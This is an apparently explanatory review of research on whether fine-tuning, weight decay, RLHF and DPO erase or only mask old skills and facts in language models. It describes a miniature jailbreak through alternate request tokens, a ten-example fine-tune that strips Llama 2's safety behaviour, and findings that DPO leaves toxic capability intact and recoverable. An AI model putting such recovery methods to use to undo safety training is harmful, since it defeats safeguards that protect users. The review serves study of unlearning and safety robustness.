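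Without decay, the slow loss of old representations seems to come from noise. Each step uses a random batch of text, so part of every update is random. Adam makes each update about as large as the learning rate η, so random updates move a weight by roughly η√t in t steps, while a steady gradient moves it by ηt. If noise erases the old representations, cutting the learning rate tenfold should make the process a hundred times slower. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate and found this pattern in the representations. The change in the model's output slowed only in proportion to the cut, as it would under a steady gradient.

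They then added decay in the AdamW form. The network stopped producing the deleted expansions at the same point as before. When decay was strong enough to act before the noise, the probe's accuracy fell after about 1/(ηλ) steps. With weaker decay, the noise acted first and decay made little difference. The experiment confirms that decay can erase an unused representation, or at least make it undetectable by a linear probe, and that this takes roughly as long as the formula predicts.

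In ordinary fine-tuning, random updates probably move most weights more than decay does. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay of 0.1, decay moves a weight of 0.02 by 0.00002 in 1,000 steps, while random updates would move it by about 0.0003. Both changes are small, at 0.1% and 1.6% of the weight.

Luo and colleagues studied a narrower version of the original task rather than an unrelated one, and most of their evidence comes from a network with 12.6 million parameters. Noise may take quite a different amount of time in a large language model, but the time weight decay takes depends only on the learning rate and the decay value.

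### Where shrinking the weights changes little

Most language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. If a weight matrix feeds directly into one, halving every number in the matrix halves the activations, and the normalisation layer scales them back up. The model's output stays the same. Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, writes this property as

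f(x; αW) = f(x; W) for every α > 0

where W is the matrix and f(x; W) is the output for input x. Weight decay multiplies the whole matrix by a number slightly below one, so in such a layer it changes the size of W and has no direct effect on what the layer computes. *Low-Rank Decay* is a preliminary draft, and Li notes that decay can still have indirect effects in real AdamW training. The basic point is older, though. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) made it for three kinds of normalisation.

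Decay also tends to shrink the layers that feed into normalisation the most. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) tracked the weights of a small network in which two layers fed into normalisation and the output layer did not. At every decay value tested, the first two layers shrank much more than the output layer. This is expected because rescaling those two layers does not change the loss, so no gradient opposes the shrinkage. A large drop in the overall size of a model's weights is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost any information.

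Normalisation cancels only the shrinkage that the whole matrix shares. If training on the new task offsets the decay of only some weights in a matrix, the rest shrink relative to them and have less influence on the output. Decay then still works towards erasing the old content, at the slow rate in the table.

Shrinking a normalised layer can also help new training overwrite it. An Adam update of a given size changes the direction of a small matrix more than that of a large one, so the layer changes faster. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) concludes that this higher effective learning rate is the main way decay influences training in networks with one common type of normalisation. A shrinkage of 0.1% over 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning would raise the effective rate by only about 0.1%.

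Decay has no effect on the original weights when a developer fine-tunes with low-rank adapters (LoRA). The fine-tuned matrix is then

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the original matrix and B and A are the add-on matrices. Training and decay change only B and A. Decay pulls their product towards zero, which moves the model back towards its state before fine-tuning. If the developer keeps the adapter in a separate file, deleting that file restores the original model exactly.

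Luo and colleagues tried a similar pull in full fine-tuning, using a rule that drew every weight towards its pretrained value instead of zero. When the pull was strong enough, their probe could still read the deleted expansions at the end of the run, even though the network didn't produce them. Stronger decay with LoRA could therefore make suppressed content less likely to be erased.

### A toy experiment with a chessboard pattern

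A personal blog post from 2026 goes further and concludes that moderate decay also protects old content in ordinary fine-tuning. The blogger trained a small network to predict whether a point on a chessboard pattern was black or white from its two coordinates. The blogger then trained the network on a smooth, saddle-shaped function of the same coordinates, leaving out the points in a circle in the middle. A control network learned only the saddle.

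The blogger then trained a probe to recover the chessboard colours inside the circle from each network's 20 output numbers. Guessing would score 50%. The scores are averages over 20 runs.

| Weight decay | Control network | Network that first learned the chessboard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.0001 | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| 0.0003 | 80.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.001 | 57.3% | 82.8% |
| 0.002 | 54.8% | 75.1% |
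| 0.01 | 54.5% | 58.6% |

At a weight decay of 0.001, the network that had learned the chessboard scored 25 points higher than the control, and at 0.01 both were near chance. The blogger took the gap as evidence that the network still remembered the chessboard, and argued that weight decay had preserved that memory. The blogger concluded that standard fine-tuning, with a decay of about 0.0001, masks unwanted information rather than deleting it.

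The scores don't support the claim that decay protects old content. As decay rose from zero to 0.001, the chessboard-trained network's score fell from 89.6% to 82.8%. A gap opened because the control's score fell much faster. The practical conclusion is about a decay of 0.0001, where the control scored slightly higher, so the experiment shows no sign of memory at that setting.

It is also unclear what the probe was detecting. Without decay, it scored 93.4% on the control, which had never been trained on a chessboard. The control's outputs evidently contained enough information about each point's position for the probe to infer the colour. The score therefore measures how much detail about position the network preserves. Training on any pattern with sharp edges might have given the first network features that preserve such detail, and those features may have survived rather than the chessboard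 itself.

A better control would be a network first trained on a different pattern, such as stripes or a board shifted by half a square. If a probe could then recover the original chessboard from it just as well, the gap would come from general features. This control would also account for differences in weight size. The first network had 300 extra training steps at ten times the later learning rate, so it may have started the second task with larger weights, which take longer to shrink.

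The blogger's code scores the probe on the same 1,000 points it was trained on. The probe has about 1,400 adjustable numbers, so it could memorise some of the answers. It could do this for both networks, but memorising is easier when a network's outputs for different points are easy to tell apart, so memorising may have widened the gap between the two scores. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their probe on new text.

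The decay values don't carry over to language models either, because the code uses plain Adam with a different form of decay from AdamW's. It adds λw to the gradient before Adam divides by the gradient's typical size. Loshchilov and Hutter call this L2 regularisation. In their analysis, it shrinks weights with large gradients relatively less, because Adam divides the penalty by the size of those gradients, whereas AdamW shrinks every weight by the same proportion.

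The difference is greatest for a weight that the new task doesn't use. Its gradient is just λw, which Adam divides by its own typical size, giving about 1 or −1. The weight therefore moves towards zero by about η at each step, almost regardless of λ. At the blogger's learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.05 would be close to zero within a few hundred steps, and the second task lasted 800. Under AdamW with the same learning rate and a decay of 0.001, the same weight would lose only 0.08% of its value in 800 steps.

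The L2 form therefore erases the completely unused weights first at every nonzero decay value in the table. The information the probe detected at 0.001 was probably in weights that the saddle task still used. The experiment is some evidence that a new task can preserve old features by reusing them, but it doesn't test how long unused weights last under AdamW. The blogger's practical conclusion may still be right, but the shrinkage formula is a better argument for it than this experiment is.

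### Decay as deliberate forgetting

Some researchers want weight decay to erase information. A network that learns continuously from a changing stream of data has limited capacity, so it benefits from forgetting outdated information. *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) treats weight decay as a way to control this forgetting. Its method, FADE, gives each weight its own decay rate and adjusts the rates during training to reduce the error on the next example.

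In the simplest test of FADE, a linear model had 20 inputs, only five of which affected the right answer. Every 20 steps, one of those five reversed its effect. FADE learned to remove about 90% of each weight on an irrelevant input at every step, and about 2% of each weight on a relevant one. The model's average squared error was 1.65 with FADE, 2.73 with the best single decay rate and 3.63 with no decay.

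Another test used images of handwritten characters and shuffled the labels every 2,500 steps. Plain gradient descent without decay got 25.8% right over the whole run, and with FADE on the final layer it got 80.7%. A well-chosen fixed decay on the final layer alone reached 80.1%, so adjusting the rates added little. The network could keep its general features for recognising characters and lose only the outdated labels.

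These results show that weight decay can effectively make a model forget when it is strong and acts on the right weights. Researchers have also used heavy decay to make image classifiers unlearn. However, these decay rates are much higher than those in language-model fine-tuning. FADE removed 90% of an irrelevant weight per step, while AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay of 0.1 removes 0.0001% per step.

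FADE would also have trouble detecting content that a new task never uses. It changes a weight's decay rate in proportion to that weight's input, so the rate stays where it started if the new data never activates the input. FADE detects old content that causes errors on new data, such as an outdated label. A memorised address causes no errors while a model learns to write code, so FADE would not detect it. Ramesh and colleagues also evaluated FADE by its predictions and did not test whether the old content was recoverable.

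A developer could instead turn up ordinary decay for every weight, but this would destroy wanted abilities along with the unwanted content. To shrink an unused weight to 1% within 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, AdamW would need a decay coefficient λ of about 460, or 4,600 times the usual value. Wang and Aitchison point out that AdamW learns weights whose size is proportional to 1/λ. With λ at 460, even a weight whose gradient always pushed it the same way would settle at about 0.002. Many weights that the model needs are larger than that, so the decay would shrink them too.

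## What does fine-tuning change inside a model?

At normal settings, weight decay barely alters old content during fine-tuning, so most of the change comes from the gradients of the new task. This change is easiest to study in a small network whose original skills are known exactly. Jain and colleagues built such networks, fine-tuned them and looked for the old skills inside. In most of their tests, fine-tuning had added a small change on top of an old skill and left the skill working.

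### A network that counts letters

The main experiment used a transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Tokens at the start of each string specified a task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters, and the string ended with the answer. Pretraining included four other kinds of task, such as finding where a letter occurs for the sixth time.

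Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks for 10,000 steps to count b's. Depending on the network, between 0.1% and 30% of the pretraining examples had already involved counting b's. The team also planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by giving each string exactly one more b than a, so a network that could count a's only had to add one.

Networks with little training in counting b's tended to use the shortcut. They did well on strings where the shortcut worked and badly on others. Their accuracy at counting a's quickly collapsed, so their answers alone suggested that they had lost that skill.

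Jain and colleagues proposed that these networks still counted the a's and then altered the result. If f(d) is the old skill applied to a string d, the fine-tuned network computes

g(f(d))

where g is a small added step, in this case adding one. They call g a wrapper. If they are right, the number of a's should still be present inside the network, and deleting g should bring back the old answers.

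### Deleting the wrapper

To find the wrapper, the team looked for weights that interfered with counting a's. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, so deleting a weight should reduce the loss most where w · ∂L/∂w is largest. They added up these values for each neuron, which they define as one row of a weight matrix, and deleted the neurons with the highest totals.

In networks that had taken the shortcut at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 of roughly 10,000 neurons was enough to restore the counting of a's, and accuracy on the new task fell. The search for neurons to delete used the correct counts of a's, so it was bound to favour deletions that helped with counting. But deleting so few neurons is a crude operation, and it seems unlikely to build a counting procedure that wasn't already there.

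The team found an even smaller wrapper in networks made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. They took a network compiled to count a's and fine-tuned it to count b's. Deleting a single weight then raised its accuracy at counting a's by more than 60%. This happened only when the fine-tuning data contained the shortcut.

Linear probes gave similar results. In most settings, they could recover the number of a's about as well from the fine-tuned network's activations as from the pretrained network's. This comparison is weaker than one with a network trained only to count b's, which might also carry some information about the number of a's.

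Jain and colleagues also built a miniature jailbreak. In pretraining, three tokens meant "count", but two of them appeared only with the letter a. The team then fine-tuned the network to count b's, using the third token. Afterwards, the network failed to count a's when the request used that token. It still counted a's perfectly when the request used either of the other two, as long as pretraining had included enough examples of counting b's.

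### Reverse fine-tuning

The team tested relearning by training the fine-tuned networks on their old task again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Networks with plenty of earlier practice at counting b's recovered the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with little practice, which had relied on the shortcut, needed about 3,000. A control network that had learned to count b's from scratch and had never counted a's took 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and did so only at the higher of two learning rates.

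The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, but the comparison was strict because the control could already count one letter, which should have made a second easier to learn. The fine-tuned networks also recovered even at the low rate.

Developers who want to suppress a skill usually train against it directly. The team tested this by training the network to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. This would overwrite the old answers in a linear model, but in this network reverse fine-tuning restored them about as fast as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and faster than in the control. Probes could still read the number of a's in most settings.

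### When fine-tuning damaged the old skill

The old skill did not always survive fine-tuning, and higher learning rates did more damage. In the compiled networks, the team could see this damage by tracking which letters the network attended to. Attention is how a transformer draws information from other positions in the text. The original a-counter attended only to a's, but after fine-tuning without the shortcut at a learning rate of 0.01, it also attended to b's. Reverse fine-tuning could still restore the old skill at that rate, but not after fine-tuning at 0.1. The team fine-tuned these networks using plain gradient descent with momentum, so the rates are not comparable with those for AdamW.

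When every fine-tuning example contained the shortcut, the network kept attending to a's, even at a learning rate that otherwise changed its attention. The network could solve the new task by counting a's, so training rewarded keeping that skill. This limits what the experiment can show about removal, because fine-tuning a chatbot to stop discussing a topic may not reward keeping its knowledge of that topic.

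The damage also depended on which steps the two tasks shared. Another compiled network found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first block and reading off the letter at the right position in its third. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to find a letter of a different rank. At a learning rate of 0.0001, training changed the reading step but not the sorting, and the network got 91% of new strings right. At 0.001, training distorted the sorting too, and accuracy was 28.5%.

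### Plot twists in children's stories

Jain and colleagues then studied a language model with 91 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a dataset of short children's stories. Each story has labels for features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist, and the model learned to write stories with the features requested. The team used three fine-tuning methods to stop it from writing twists. All three removed stories with twists from the training data, and the first made no other change. The second also attached the twist label at random to the remaining stories, so that the model learned to ignore the request. The third instead attached the twist label to stories with foreshadowing.

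In reverse fine-tuning, each model then trained on stories with twists. The control, which had seen no twists in pretraining, received the same training. A classifier with 92% accuracy labeled each new story as having a twist or not.

| Fine-tuning against twists | Learning rate | Before reverse fine-tuning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
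| Filtering and random labels | higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and swapped labels | higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and random labels | lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Filtering and swapped labels | lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| None (control that never saw twists) | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models put twists in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. But four of the six had never stopped writing twists and started well above the control. Only the two models with random labels started at the control's 12%, and they reached 56% and 44%. The samples also seem small. All but one of the percentages in the table are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories each, so the gap between 44% and 31% would be two stories.

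The loss on stories with twists is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on a classifier or a handful of samples. During reverse fine-tuning, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the never-trained control never reached. Linear probes also distinguished stories with twists from stories without them almost as well as in the original model, and better than in the control. The higher learning rate removed somewhat more of this information. Recognising a twist is a different skill from writing one, but the probes and the loss together make it likely that most of the original ability remained.

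Jain and colleagues conclude that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on a seemingly unrelated task. Reverse fine-tuning does not test this, because it retrains the model on its original task. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers more direct support. In networks trained on logical formulas, erased concepts re-emerged after fine-tuning on unrelated concepts.

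### Spurious forgetting

The wrapper experiments mostly concern skills. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested facts, and found that a model can fail to answer questions about them while still storing nearly all of them. They summarise the idea as

Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge

Underlying knowledge is what the model has stored, and task alignment is its ability to apply that knowledge to a given task. The formula is loose, because a model with all the knowledge and no alignment would score near zero, which fits multiplying the two better than adding them.

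To separate them, Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work. They pretrained a small model from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about people in those biographies. This stage, Task 0, taught the model a question format but no new facts. Task 1 used the same format for 20,000 people who had not appeared in the earlier training, so the model also had to learn new facts.

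Within the first 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The team then took copies of the model from many points in training, trained each for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. As in Deeb and Roger's relearning test, the training half did not contain the answers to the other half, so a model without the knowledge would have scored close to zero.

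Copies of the model from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100% accuracy on the untouched half. At the end of Task 1, after 62,500 steps, the model got only about 11% of the old answers right before recovery training and 96% after it. This is strong evidence that the facts were still in the weights, though the missing 4% may be real loss.

Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which different stages of training moved the model's weights. The first 150 steps of Task 1 moved the weights in nearly the same space of directions as Task 0 had, and the gradients of the two tasks pointed in opposite directions at that point. The team concluded that these steps mainly undid the earlier alignment. Later steps moved the lower layers, including the layer that turns tokens into numbers, in nearly perpendicular directions.

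The collapse can take more than 150 steps. In other runs with AdamW, it came after about 200 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 600 steps at 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁷. With less new data, only 20 or 200 people per task, the model forgot little, so there was not much to recover.

Freezing the lower layers during Task 1 prevented part of the collapse, raising final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to as much as 44% without any old data. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Both results indicate that the model did not have to overwrite the old facts to make room for the new ones.

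A follow-up, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), argues that task alignment is usually only a few tokens deep. On this view, fine-tuning disrupts the first few words of an answer, and the rest fails because it depends on them.

### How new facts can hide old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a more detailed explanation of why old facts disappear from a model's answers. They treat a store of facts as a table that maps keys to answers. The key for fact i is

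kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a part that all keys share, eᵢ is a part specific to the fact, and α sets how much they share. Questions about different people's birthplaces, for instance, have most of their wording in common. A weight matrix turns each key into a hidden state h, from which the model reads the answer.

When the model learns new facts, each gradient step also moves the hidden states of old facts, because their keys overlap. To a good approximation, an old hidden state changes at the rate

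dh/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' hidden states. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact. All the old hidden states therefore move together, and the differences between them, which encode the individual answers, stay largely intact. But if the new answers are all of one kind, the shared movement pushes every prediction towards that kind, and the model stops giving the old answers.

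This suggests that the old facts could return without any reminder. Once the model starts to learn the new facts one by one, the shared shift interferes. Normalisation holds hidden states to a fixed size, so a large shift leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Training then reduces the shift, and the model can recall the old facts again.

Palit and colleagues saw this in a small transformer that they pretrained on two groups of 2,000 invented people, with each group's details drawn from separate lists of possible answers. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose details all came from the second group's lists. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those people, and then slowly declined. Subtracting the shared part of the change from the model's outputs removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

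### Tests in larger models

The same team repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, which learned its facts from real text. They tracked 422 facts that the model already knew and fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers began with different tokens. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, recall of the old facts fell while the model had learned almost none of the new ones, then recovered, then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts fell and never recovered.

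Palit and colleagues think the products behaved differently because a product's name gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift remains useful and is never reversed during training. The two datasets also differ in other ways, and the result comes from only one model. Whatever the explanation, old facts may stay hidden for as long as fine-tuning continues.

To find out whether the old facts were still there, the team took the total change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and subtracted the strongest direction of that change from the weights. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also removed some of the new facts. The result shows that a narrow part of the change was hiding the old facts, which fits the idea of a wrapper. The edit is no use as a recovery attack because it requires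 the original weights, and anyone who has those already has the old facts.

Zheng and colleagues tested larger models but measured only their behaviour. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, totally obedient identity cut its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, because ten examples could hardly erase what extensive safety training had taught. The conclusion is plausible, but they didn't try the ten refusals on a model that had never had safety training. Such a model might also learn to refuse from ten examples, since refusing is simple and the reply is much the same every time.

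They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight varied tasks, one after another. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped as low as zero, then rebounded while the model was learning a later one. This suggests the model had not lost the ability, though the later tasks could have retaught some of it.

Luo and colleagues looked for the same separation between behaviour and knowledge in natural language. They pretrained an eight-layer transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal activations still differed between real and shuffled French sentences until about step 100, when the difference began to fade. Up to that point, a little training on French immediately restored the model's ability to write it. Relearning was much slower afterwards. A model trained on English and Turkish behaved similarly,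 so the effect does not depend on the two languages being similar.

This supports the distinction between suppression and loss, but the old representations started to fade soon after the old behaviour stopped, much sooner than in the team's artificial language.

The pattern was also less reliable in existing models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, on data that used one particular style of indentation or string formatting. They tested whether the models kept their knowledge of other styles after they stopped using them, and found a similar separation between knowledge and use only in limited cases. This result is the closest to a failed replication among these experiments, and it suggests that suppressing a behaviour does not always leave the underlying skill intact.

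Researchers who trace circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task, have a related disagreement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites 2024 evidence that fine-tuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening circuits the model already has. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that such findings may not apply when a model starts out poor at a task and must learn it from the new data, and it studies five mathematical tasks of that kind. The objection also applies to wrappers, because a model with no useful skill for the new task has nothing to wrap and must change in some other way.

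*TuCo* (2025) describes the work of Jain and colleagues as a custom analysis of synthetic tasks. It proposes a way to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to each response of a large model. This measurement could show where fine-tuning affects a response, but researchers would still need a relearning test to show that an old skill remains in the model.

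## What does RLHF change inside a model?

Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves old skills intact, and the KL penalty is another reason to expect the same of RLHF. The mathematics shows which outputs would be ideal under that penalty. Researchers have also looked inside real models, mostly ones trained with DPO, to see what happened to toxic language, unsafe answers and bias.

### The ideal policy

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the old model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that one set of output probabilities does this best:

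π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the old model gives to answer y after prompt x, r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, rewrite the objective for any policy π as

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The formula also covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which differs only in the source of the reward (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

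The formula multiplies every old probability by a positive number, so a low reward can make an answer less likely but not impossible. Korbak and colleagues describe a different target from the usual objective, for a model that must never swear. It gives every text containing a swear word a probability of zero and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a bad one with a reward of 0 and a good one with a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The formula divides the odds of the bad answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the old model gave the bad answer 20% of the time, its probability falls to about 0.001%, and a tester would need around 88,000 samples to expect to see it once. If the old model gave the bad answer 99.9% of the time in another context, the same division leaves it at about 4%. The rewards and β are the same in both cases,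 so the difference comes entirely from the old model.

Anyone who knows the rewards and β can also reverse the calculation. Multiplying the new odds by e¹⁰ turns 0.001% back into 20%. A model's outputs depend on its weights, so a model that reached the ideal policy exactly would still contain everything that could be learned from the old model's output probabilities on those prompts. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, RLHF would have removed none of that information.

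Real models may not reach this ideal. Practical algorithms only approximate the objective, and the penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, so it does not penalize larger changes on other prompts. The formula also describes only the model's outputs, not which weights produce them. A probability above zero is not a sign of memory, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to nearly any string of tokens, including facts it never learned. A better sign would be a higher probability than a control model gives when it was never trained on the fact.

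DPO has the same ideal policy. Its loss for one pair of answers is

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] )

where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two terms grows. If one answer wins every comparison, training without end would therefore push the rejected answer towards zero relative to the preferred one. Real training runs stop after a limited number of steps.

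### When the penalty is weak or absent

Some recent training uses little or no KL penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 for school mathematics problems, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes training with no penalty, no reference model and no weight decay. Both use rewards that a program can check rather than human preferences. At β = 0.001, the formula would reduce the probability of even the 99.9% answer to a number with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point.

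Korbak and colleagues show that without any penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring answer, or a few answers if they tie. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then does not refer to the old model, which makes catastrophic forgetting possible.

RLHF is unlikely to eliminate a bad answer completely, because in this kind of reinforcement learning the model learns only from answers it writes itself. Once a bad answer appears in only one of 88,000 samples, training almost never encounters it and so does little to make it rarer.

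Learning from its own answers also seems to keep a model close to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better. How much a model forgot depended on the KL divergence between the new and old models on the new task. Lambert attributes the difference mainly to the source of the answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model towards a fixed set of answers that it might never have written, while reinforcement learning selects among answers it already gives. These experiments measured performance, so they can't show that anything unwanted stayed in the weights, but they suggest that reinforcement learning is a poor way to erase old content.

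The weights may also change little. In PRIME, one of the cases in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning never updated 72% of the weights. It consistently updated 20%, and for the other 8% the updates cancelled out. The changed weights were spread through the network rather than concentrated in a few layers. Rounding may explain why some weights never changed. An unchanged weight keeps its old value, but changes elsewhere may stop the model from using it.

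### Reweighting old behaviour and creating new

If post-training only changes how likely a model's existing answers are, it can make a model look more capable without giving it any new ability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the ideal policy to explain how. For two answers a and b to the same prompt, it gives

log [π*(a)/π*(b)] = log [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

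A rare answer becomes more likely than a common one when its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the original odds against it. With a reward advantage of 1 and β = 0.1, this happens unless the original model was more than 22,000 times as likely to give the common answer. Near that point, a small change in training can make the rare answer common, which could be mistaken for a sudden new skill. Li and Liu call this a free-energy perspective because the objective has the same form as free energy in physics, which balances energy against entropy.

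In one account, "accessible support" means the behaviour a model can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Post-training that makes this behaviour more reliable is called elicitation, and post-training that extends the range of behaviour is called creation. Elicitation can make a common behaviour more consistent, or it can make a behaviour common that previously appeared only when the model was sampled many times. Creation is needed when success depends on a long chain of unlikely steps, which a model may complete only with search, tools or feedback along the way. Some behaviour stays out of reach until the model gets new information or a different kind of training.

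On this view, either method can add new abilities or only amplify existing ones, depending on where its answers and feedback come from. For example, supervised fine-tuning can add a skill if its examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning may only amplify what the base model already does. This qualifies the elicitation interpretation Lambert describes.

Li and Liu write about gaining abilities, but the same distinction applies to suppressing them. If training cuts an answer's probability from 20% to 0.001%, a tester who takes 100 samples will almost certainly miss it. Someone who takes a million samples, or finds a context in which the old model was almost certain of the answer, can still get it. There is no agreed measure of accessible support, so any claim that training has removed a behaviour from it should state the sampling budget.

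### How DPO makes GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced the effect of DPO inside GPT-2 medium, an early model from OpenAI with 355 million parameters. Each of its 24 layers has an MLP block, a group of 4,096 neurons that adds information to the model's running internal state. If x is that state, the block adds

Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

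Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The function φ turns the match between x and kᵢ into the strength of the neuron's response, and the neuron adds vᵢ to the state in proportion to that strength. Adding vᵢ makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

To find the neurons that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe, and the top ones promoted swear words and insults. These vectors influence what the model writes, since subtracting one of them from the model's final state reduced its average toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, as scored by an automated classifier.

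The team next applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic value vectors also hardly changed, so they still promoted the same words when active.

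The toxic neurons were less active after DPO. Many small weight changes in earlier layers had together shifted the running state away from the region where these neurons respond. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic capability without removing it. To test the idea, they multiplied seven of the toxic neurons' key vectors by ten, which made those neurons respond more strongly. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model's predictions on ordinary text got no worse.

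This is good evidence that the toxic neurons still worked after DPO. It is weaker evidence that the edit reversed DPO's effect, because the same edit might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic. In either case, DPO reduced the model's tendency to write toxic text but left much of its ability to do so.

The changes were spread over many layers, unlike the small wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference, since it discourages large changes, but they didn't test this.

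### A more distributed explanation

Later work found that the toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, took four models that had not yet been trained with DPO and set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to the average values those neurons had after DPO. This reduced toxicity much less than DPO did.

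| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Four neuron groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons' share of DPO's reduction in toxicity ranged from 2.5% in Gemma to 24% in GPT-2. Yang and colleagues used a different toxicity classifier from Lee and colleagues, so the two groups' GPT-2 scores aren't comparable.

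Most of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from small activation shifts across all the MLP neurons. Lowering the activation of a neuron whose value vector points in the toxic direction reduces toxicity, as does raising the activation of one whose vector points the other way. Either kind may start with a positive or a slightly negative activation, which gives the four groups in the table. DPO shifted between 52% and 58% of the neurons against toxicity and the rest towards it, leaving a net reduction.

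Changing only the four groups reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, and by more in two models. This was partly to be expected, because the team had put only helpful shifts into the groups. The small effect of the toxic neurons is therefore more informative.

This changes the account of how DPO works, but it isn't evidence that DPO removes toxic content. In all four models, the value vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals after DPO. Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks the harmful capability, and that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might expose it.

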